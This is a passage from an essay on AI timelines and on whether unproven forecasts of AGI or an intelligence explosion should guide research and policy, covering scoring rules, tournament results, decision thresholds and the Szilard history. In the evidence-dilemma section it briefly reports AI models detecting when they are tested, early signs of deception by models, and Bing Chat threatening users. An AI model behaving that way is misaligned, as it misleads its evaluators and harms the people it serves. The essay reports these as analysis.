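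Several things could stop the loop even after it crossed the threshold. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow. Training runs can also take three months or more. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double that speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. If the robot reaches only the lower branches, it can clear them very quickly and then have nothing left to do.

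### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad places the burden of proof on believers. But "no transformative AI before 2045" is also an unproven prediction. Someone who is 95% sure of it must think the chance of arrival averages no more than about 1 in 350 per year until then. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. Given that much effort, anyone who puts the yearly chance that low also needs to argue for it.

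Credences also have to add up to 100%. A sceptic who lowers their credence in arrival before 2045 must raise it for a later arrival or for none at all, so they cannot give every unproven option a low credence.

The burden of proof isn't quite equal, however. An intelligence explosion requires returns to stay high through many rounds of improvement, and there are many ways they might not. Thorstad is therefore right to start with a lower prior for the explosion than for its denial. The skeptic's advantage is much smaller against the claim that some kind of transformative AI will arrive by 2045, because AI could transform the world without an intelligence explosion.

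How low the prior should be depends on which history one looks at. Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper set off an argument about this on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter said that economic growth had accelerated for most of human history, and that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can replace most workers and the proceeds can pay for more AI. A defender of the paper replied that growth had shifted from slower to faster periods but was at most exponential within each, and that none of this is about machine intelligence.

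A reader who looks mainly at the record of individual research fields might start with a 1% probability of an explosion, and one who looks mainly at the long history of the economy might start with 10%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten would raise these to 9% and 53%. The two readers could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether an explosion is likely. Thorstad's rule requires strong evidence for an improbable claim, but it doesn't specify which prior to use.

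Another commenter complained that it was unclear what evidence would satisfy Thorstad, short of the explosion itself. A reasonable answer now is estimates of r that stay well above 1 as the data improve, or a productivity gain of more than 15% per index point that holds across several models. Either would be much more likely if an explosion were possible than if it were not. Estimates of r that settled well below 1 would be equally clear evidence against the possibility of an explosion, but today's measurements are not clear evidence for either conclusion.

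### Human-level AI without an explosion

All of this concerns what happens after machines become about as good as people at AI research. Thorstad says almost nothing in his argument about when that will be. He cites surveys in which the median researcher gave human-level AI a 50% chance within about forty years, and doesn't dispute them.

Suppose a reader thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2045 and that, if it does, an intelligence explosion has a 20% chance of following by then. The chance of both is 12%. If Thorstad persuades her to lower the second figure to 5%, the chance of an explosion falls to 3%, but the chance of AGI is still 60%. The remaining 57% is the chance that by 2045 machines can do most intellectual work but have not far surpassed people.

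That future could still be very unusual. A commenter on Harris's summary proposed reserving the word "singularity" for a tenfold growth of the world economy within a decade, or about 26% a year. Growth that fast would take much more than automating many jobs, but it wouldn't require a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Thorstad calls weaker economic claims of this kind highly contentious but worth serious consideration, and he leaves them out of his argument.

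## Are probabilities for an unprecedented event too unreliable to use?

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, and some critics deny that anyone can justify one for an event without precedent. The best-known recent version of this argument comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that nobody can estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity well enough for governments to act on the figure. They asked readers to imagine them announcing an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Nobody would take that seriously without evidence, and they think a probability of extinction deserves the same treatment.

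### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. The forecaster can count past cases, reason from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust their judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by about 20%. Choosing comparable cases is harder for political events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, suggested treating a Greek exit as a case of failed negotiations, of states withdrawing from international agreements, or of forced currency conversions. For extinction by AI, people have proposed extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people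 at once as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these forecasts differ in degree, but argue that none of the cases proposed for AI shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has ever recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers can estimate how often one occurs by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Physics and data from nuclear weapons tests give the energy needed to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Together these give a usable probability, so a lack of precedent doesn't by itself rule one out. AI has no comparable theory. The nearest equivalent is the assumption, made by Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil, that human-level AI needs about as much computing as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor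 consider that assumption much less reliable than the physics of asteroids. It also doesn't address whether people would keep control of the machine.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Even a forecaster with an excellent record may not deserve trust here. Someone who is good at predicting elections has shown no skill at predicting alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is just as far from anything forecasters have proved they can predict.

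They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible, but we can't infer the size of the error from either.

### Who needs a justification?

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard than other decision-makers. They think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, some would lose much more than others, and officials would owe the hardest-hit companies a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch.

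They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find the forecasts helpful. They also set a lower standard for forecasts that support lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption.

These exemptions cover most of the decisions that the unproven-forecast objection is about. A scientist who picks a research topic, or a charity that funds one, takes away nobody's freedom. A public agency must explain how it spends taxpayers' money, but that applies to every grant, including the many whose results nobody can predict. Someone could therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's whole argument and still let timing claims influence research.

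### From extinction to arrival dates

The argument is also weaker against forecasts of AGI's arrival than against forecasts of extinction, because people can check a clearly defined AGI forecast once its deadline passes, while no one would be left to check a correct prediction of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think AI milestones are easier to forecast, because a forecaster who has done well on earlier milestones has shown some relevant skill.

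The missing theory remains a problem, because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a researcher. The reference class for AGI is better than the one for extinction because there are past milestones to count, but none of them was AGI. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion have weaker evidence behind them, because nobody has observed AI progress beyond the human level. Selection effects apply to all these forecasts.

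Another problem with predicted arrival dates is that the milestone may be defined too weakly. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought the question meant little for policy, because a machine only had to do well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly criticises another Metaculus definition of AGI because a system could satisfy it without being able to do most remote jobs.

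A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different problem, which is that forecasters have to assume something about what people will do. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect it, then estimate how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such natural baseline, because it advances only when people develop it. Two forecasters may therefore disagree about AGI by 2030 only because one expects governments to slow development. They can avoid this by stating their assumptions, as Lifland and colleagues did when they forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

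### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor's most technical argument is that a forecaster's track record cannot show whether they exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports that probability, and G does too, except that G never gives a figure below 1%. F is better by construction, so the question is how long their scores would take to show it.

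The logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster assigned to what happened. Someone who says 90% scores −0.11 if the event occurs and −2.30 if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better.

If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage is about

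ε²/4 = 0.000025.

Luck has a much larger effect on the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so with N forecasts the typical effect of luck on the average is

√(0.1/N).

This shrinks to roughly the size of F's advantage only when N is around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, F's advantage is of order ε³ and N has to be around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overstates tiny risks.

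That conclusion depends on F and G forecasting different events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out, and about a hundred thousand questions are enough under either rule. About a thousand of those would have a true probability below 1%. About five of those thousand events would happen, as F would expect, while G would expect ten. The error is therefore detectable in principle, although a thousand questions about very unlikely events is a demanding test, and passing it would not prove that anyone understands AI.

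The problem is much smaller for most arrival dates, because forecasters usually give them probabilities well above 1%. If one forecaster keeps saying 40% when the true figure is 20%, about 45 independent questions are usually enough to show that a rival who says 20% is better. AI questions are rarely independent, so in practice it would take more. Very early dates are still hard to judge, since a forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance within four years is in the same range as G.

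Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules encourage high estimates. They point out that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, and they think someone with a wide range in mind should therefore report the higher end. But a high estimate in that situation is not really a bias. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the right probability for them to report is the average, about 0.5%. That looks high on a range that extends down to one in a million, but given those beliefs it has the best expected logarithmic score.

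### What the 2022 tournament found

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest in which most participants underestimated AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mainly specialists in particular risks. Participants exchanged arguments in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. The organisers offered bonuses for persuasive arguments. Because they could not score forecasts of extinction against outcomes, they also rewarded participants for predicting the others' forecasts.

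The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. Four months of paid argument hardly changed this disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found its persistence hard to explain if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It made more sense if they were seeking confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where no one would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

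The wording of a question may also affect the answers. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that in a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An institute employee replied that this probably affected the tournament less, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still be large.

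The tournament also asked about arrival dates, including whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by a given year. Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the institute, gives the medians below. The last column compares odds because probabilities near 100% can differ only slightly.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
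| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 10 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 3 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 2 |

Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, so their figures are rough. The two groups' odds were furthest apart for the two least likely outcomes, extinction and very early AGI. Their odds of AGI by 2050 were closer but still differed by 25 percentage points, which would matter to a planner.

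Definitions made as much difference as expertise. In a survey shortly after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, lower than their figure for Bostrom's announcement by 2050, despite the later deadline. In the survey, AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative. The survey also had more respondents and no reward for accuracy, so the definition may not explain the whole drop.

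The results so far do not show which group to believe. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. A participant's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimate of any long-term risk. For extinction, this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate is right.

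More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one, because both groups thought he was unlikely to affirm it.

Superforecasters and experts differ less in newer forecasts. In 2022, the median date for an AI system that could pass a set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test, was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel this year, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, only three years before the experts' 2050. The definitions used in 2022 and this year differ too much for a direct comparison, and both groups could still be wrong.

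### Why state a number at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defence of doing so. Such a probability is usually understood as a credence, or degree of belief. Someone who gives AGI a 25% chance by 2040 should think $25 a fair price to pay for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then. Although AGI can arrive at most once, we can still test that person's figures by checking a long run of their forecasts about other unique events.

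This shows that the number has a meaning, but not that it is accurate. A forecaster who says 1% and one who says 60% can each be internally consistent. The dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore mostly about how much evidence supports a given number.

Molly Hickman, who helped run the tournament and later worked at Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Words such as "unlikely" are a poor substitute for numbers because people interpret them very differently. When the CIA analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to common phrases like this, their answers for a single phrase varied widely.

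Hickman also values the record of how forecasts change. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of forecasters responding to news, but wars are far more common than new kinds of intelligence, and one success is weak evidence of the forecasters' general accuracy.

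In her other example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and Hickman puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and now raises their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. Hickman had given it an 80% chance and raises her estimate only to 10.2%. She argues that the size of each change shows what each person had been expecting.

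The sceptic's figures can't all be right, however. Even if every possible route to extinction began with such an attack, the risk after it could be no higher than

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in ten thousand. This mistake supports Hickman's case for numbers, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only promised to become "much more worried".

Funding decisions depend on how likely an event is, even when the funder declines to estimate a probability. If a funder could spend $1 million on work that would be worth $20 million if AGI arrived by 2040 and nothing otherwise, then on financial grounds alone the project would be worth funding only if the chance of AGI by 2040 were at least 5%. A funder who rejects the project because the date is unknowable is acting as though the chance were below 5%. The rejection doesn't imply a more exact estimate, and a real funder might have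 a better use for the money. But uncertainty about the date is not in itself a better reason to reject the project than to fund it.

Narayanan and Kapoor face the same difficulty. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and they argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman asked what range they meant and how much restrictions would increase the risk. A reader of their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That rule is reasonable for restrictions, but it doesn't help to choose between two research projects, because neither project restricts anyone.

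### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting ignorance separately. Lohn uses a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory and illustrates it with a die.

You have seen three of the die's six sides. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

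- You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence for a star supports a figure of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.
- Only the two blank sides rule out a star, so up to four sides could have one. This gives 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility.

He records such a state of knowledge as a confidence triplet [C, N, I]. C is the certainty that the event will happen, N the certainty that it won't, and I the ignorance that remains. The three add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

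Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C/(C + N).

Very different triplets can give the same probability. Lohn gives the example of a group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Their triplet might be [0.25, 0.75, 0] if they think they know everything relevant and have strong evidence against a catastrophe, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if they know almost nothing. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

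Now apply this to an arrival date. Two experts, Ana and Ben, both give AGI a 25% chance by 2040.

| Question | Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, AGI by 2040 | [0.1, 0.3, 0.6] | 10% | 25% | 70% |
| Ben, AGI by 2040 | [0.2, 0.6, 0.2] | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Ana, AGI by 2050 | [0.2, 0.2, 0.6] | 20% | 50% | 80% |

A survey would record Ana and Ben as agreeing about 2040. Ben has more evidence on both sides and thinks most of it counts against arrival. Ana mainly doesn't know, perhaps because she can't tell whether gains on tests will carry over to real research. Better data on that question could change her 25% estimate a lot and would probably change Ben's less. Her two rows also have to be consistent. Any evidence that AGI will arrive by 2040 is also evidence that it will arrive by 2050, so C can't fall and N can't rise when the deadline moves later.

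The method does not make the underlying judgements more reliable. Lohn says that policymakers should be as sceptical of an expert's Belief as of an expert's probability, since both are attempts to quantify the unknowable. Belief may even be less accurate, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

The method for converting a triplet to a probability is also open to dispute. Lohn's formula leaves out the ignorance and calculates the probability from the other two numbers. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would instead give Ana a 40% chance of AGI by 2040, rather than 25%. The more ignorance a triplet contains, the more the result can depend on this choice.

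Combining experts' estimates is even harder. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If neither has any evidence against it, their combined Belief is 32%. If each instead assigns the remainder to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of 4.2%. Another gives 3%, with a Plausibility of 32%, because it counts their disagreement as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results and that none of them is always best. Experts on AI timelines are also rarely independent, because they read much of the same research.

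Mistakes in such a forecast would also be hard to catch. If Ana gave the same triplet for many events, and 15% or 65% of them happened, either result would fall between her Belief and her Plausibility. A planner who consults her still has to choose between the 10%, the 25% and the 70% when deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2040.

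## When is it reasonable to act on a prediction that nobody can prove?

A planner may not need to choose between Ana's 10%, 25% and 70%, because all three might lead to the same decision. Whether they do depends on how much preparing would cost and how much good it would do.

### A threshold for action

Let p be the probability of a loss if nobody prepares for it, L the size of the loss, f the share of it that preparing would prevent, and C the cost of preparing. On average, preparing is worthwhile if

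p × L × f > C.

Suppose research that costs $100 million would prevent 1% of a $1 trillion loss. If the loss is coming, the research saves $10 billion, a hundred times its cost, so it breaks even when the probability of the loss is 1%.

Here p is the probability of the loss, which is lower than the probability of AGI. If the planner thinks AGI by 2040 would have a one-in-five chance of causing such a loss, Ana's three figures become 2%, 5% and 14%. All are above 1%, so the planner can fund the research without deciding which to believe.

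The table shows where the break-even probability moves if one of the other inputs is ten times lower or higher.

| Input | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the research ($100 million) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Size of the loss ($1 trillion) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of the loss prevented (1%) | 10% | 0.1% |

If p is 5%, a tenfold error in the wrong direction in any input, including p, would reverse the decision, so the decision depends most on the input most likely to be that wrong. The cost is the most reliable input, because the funder sets the budget. The share prevented, f, is usually the least reliable, because it is a guess about what research will achieve before anyone has done it, and the true figure could be zero. A funder therefore often has more reason to worry about f than about p, the input that the unproven-forecast objection concerns.

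### What waiting costs

The funder could also wait for better evidence, which is useful only if it might change the decision. Suppose p is 5%, and in five years the funder will know for certain whether the loss is coming. There is a 95% chance that waiting saves the $100 million, which is worth $95 million on average. But if the loss is coming, research that starts five years late may finish too late. Starting now has an expected benefit of $500 million, so waiting pays only if the delay would forfeit less than 19% of it. In general, that limit is

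(1 − p)C / (p × L × f).

| Probability of the loss | Largest share of the benefit worth giving up to wait |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 66% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 25% | 3% |

Waiting therefore makes most sense when the probability is only just above the threshold.

How much benefit a delay loses depends on how long the project takes. The forecaster in the first section, whose median for AGI was 2045, would give a ten-year project that starts now a 76% chance of finishing before AGI. If it starts in five years, the chance is 60%. Waiting would lose about 21% of the benefit, so at a probability of 5% she should start now, but only by a narrow margin. For a two-year project, the same delay would lose about 13%, and she could wait. Both results assume that five years will settle the question completely. If she is likely to be as unsure in 2031 as she is today, waiting is much less useful.

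### Would anyone recognise the signal?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that people who wait for a signal everybody accepts will not get one. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students on their own responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough.

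Yudkowsky thought people were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but people leave when it rings because they know that everyone else has heard it too. He expected there to be evidence that AGI was coming, but never a shared signal like an alarm. Whenever a system does something impressive, critics can reply that the task was easier than people had thought, which was a fair comment on the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997.

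Yudkowsky also argued that experts often cannot foresee advances in their own field. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. At one conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one of which was a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything.

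Yudkowsky's historical examples are one-sided, because he picked technologies that came sooner than experts expected, and many advances in AI came later. He concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. His claim that there would be no agreed signal that AGI is near has held up better. Forecasters who read METR's November report on Anthropic still disagreed about whether to expect superintelligence in 2027. But this disagreement is no evidence that AGI is near, because we should expect it even if AGI is fifty years away.

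One reader of the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. A research funder could likewise choose a milestone in advance, even a slightly arbitrary one, and decide what to do when AI reaches it. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people who want to wait should have a schedule of what to start and when. If aliens were due to land in thirty years, he says, anyone who proposed doing nothing today without such a schedule would just be procrastinating.

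### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the government version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. In the first edition (2025), the only stated risk of acting early was that measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary". The newer wording is fairer to people who want to wait because it includes the possibility of harm from acting early.

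It is also unclear how much evidence waiting would bring. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Companies keep much of what they know private. Models have also become more likely to detect a test, so a reassuring result may not mean that a model is safe. Still, some evidence does arrive. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns, including early signs of deception by AI models, had been "only theoretical until this year" but now had some empirical support.

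In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that they have to act before the evidence is clear, because nobody can wait to observe a harm severe enough to damage humanity before deciding how to prevent it. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they prefer safeguards that developers can quickly add to current training methods over approaches that might offer better theoretical guarantees but not be ready in time.

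Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later. They are willing to work on unproven risks, but they give priority to those where they can foresee how AI would get the necessary abilities.

### Should evidence come first?

Others want stronger evidence before governments act. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence before adopting highly committal policies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later discussed the evidence dilemma in its own argument for evidence-based policy.

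There are good reasons for this demand. A rule written before anyone understands the risk may target the wrong thing. For example, some governments decide which models need extra precautions by how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, and such a rule may miss those improvements. Early rules can also be hard to repeal. Policymakers can't prepare for every conceivable danger, so they need some way to choose between them. Evidence about how a harm would happen also makes a measure against it more likely to work, which raises f.

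Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is not a fair sample. When Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. And there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

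Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who said that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison with tobacco is weaker than their point about unfair samples. The tobacco industry was denying strong evidence, available by the mid-1960s, that smoking causes cancer, whereas there is not yet strong evidence for an intelligence explosion.

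Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. This kind limits how developers work, for instance by making them register their largest models or report serious incidents, and so it produces the missing evidence.

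The two sides disagree less than they seem to. According to Casper and colleagues, Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry and incident reporting, but did not say what regulators should do about either. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether governments should compel companies to supply the evidence. Casper and colleagues call the downside of unnecessary registration practically negligible. That seems right for filling in a form, but less so for the independent risk assessments that are also among their fifteen proposals.

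### Szilard and the chain reaction

In the early 1930s Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed hopes of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent.

According to Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history*, Szilard stepped off a London kerb on 12 September 1933 and saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work. If an atom split when a neutron hit it and released two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on. After eighty rounds, more than 10^24 atoms would have split. But Szilard did not know which element would do this. In a recollection printed by The New York Review of Books, he said he did not even see what experiments he would need to find it. Physicists did not discover fission, the splitting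 of heavy atoms such as uranium, until the end of 1938.

Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret, according to AI Impacts. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Katja Grace asked the historian of nuclear secrecy how this could have helped prevent a danger, since a patent usually makes an idea more public. Her longer study of Szilard for MIRI concluded that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention, whichever he had intended, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015).

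When Szilard learned of fission in early 1939, he saw that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, but nobody had yet shown that it could. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi, who knew as much about neutrons as anyone, what he thought of the idea. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which campaigns against superintelligence, retells the exchange. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said 10%, which Rabi did not consider remote.

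Yudkowsky's essay includes Fermi among the experts who failed to foresee what was coming, because in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. This appears to be the same estimate. If so, treating the 10% chance of a chain reaction as zero would have been a mistake, but the forecast itself was not.

Leo Szilard got physicists to withhold many sensitive results from publication, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. MIRI concludes that this paper led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes. Szilard then persuaded Albert Einstein to send President Roosevelt a letter, which Physics World's *Leo Szilard* dates to 2 August 1939. According to the Nuclear Museum, the letter warned that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible and asked the government to support a large experiment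 to find out whether such a reaction could be sustained. The experiment succeeded in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

Szilard never had proof when he acted, but he asked more of other people as the evidence improved. In 1934 he needed little more than a patent application. By 1939, when physicists knew about fission, he was asking colleagues not to publish their findings and a government to pay for a test.

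Szilard's achievement is harder to judge. Physics World credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. MIRI credits it with leading to a committee on uranium, but doubts that this committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German programme on average, but that programme was far behind for other reasons. Although he was right about the technology, f may still have been small.

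People tell this story because Szilard was right. Other inventors of the 1930s presumably had equally bold ideas that came to nothing, and few people have heard of them. To learn how often early action is worthwhile, we would need a list of everyone who acted on similar evidence, including those who were wrong. AI Impacts has begun to collect other early efforts to prevent new risks, but its page so far mainly covers which cases are similar enough to include and doesn't establish which of them worked. If only one such prediction in fifty came true, it could still make sense to act on all of them if acting cost only as much as a patent, but not if it cost as much as the Manhattan Project.

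### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The problem with this threshold is that a large enough L can justify action however small p is. Bostrom illustrated this in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises in return to use magic the next day to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal gives this a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over.

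This reasoning clearly goes wrong somewhere, although philosophers disagree about where. One problem is that nobody can tell a chance of one in 10 quadrillion from one a million times smaller, so the mugger can always raise his offer faster than his victim can justify lowering the probability. Some philosophers respond by ignoring probabilities below a certain level, and others by limiting how much any outcome can be worth.

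A 5% chance of a $1 trillion loss is different from Pascal's mugging, in which an enormous claimed payoff makes up for a tiny probability. Homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely, and $1 trillion is an ordinary sum for a large economy. If the probability were one in a billion, the $100 million of research would break even only if the loss came to $10 quintillion, tens of thousands of times what the world produces in a year. An advocate who needs numbers like that is making the mugger's argument. One check is to cap the loss at a modest figure and see whether the research still looks worthwhile.

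The probability that any one researcher will make the difference may also be tiny, even when the danger is quite likely, but this is less of a problem. If a thousand researchers together prevent 1% of a loss, each prevents a thousandth of a percent on average. It would be strange to call the programme reasonable but each researcher's work unreasonable because that person is so unlikely to make the difference.

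### The precautionary principle

People who want to act before there is proof often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a mild and a strict version. Governments adopted the mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version contradicts the objection that unproven forecasts shouldn't guide action, but it gives little guidance, since someone still has to work out which measures are cost-effective.

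The strict version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this would forbid inaction as well. For example, developing more powerful AI might cause a catastrophe, but stopping might delay a cure for a disease that kills millions, and nobody can prove that either choice is safe. The principle seems to give an answer only because people apply it to just one of the two risks. Sunstein's objection refutes the strict version but not the mild one.

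### When action might make things worse

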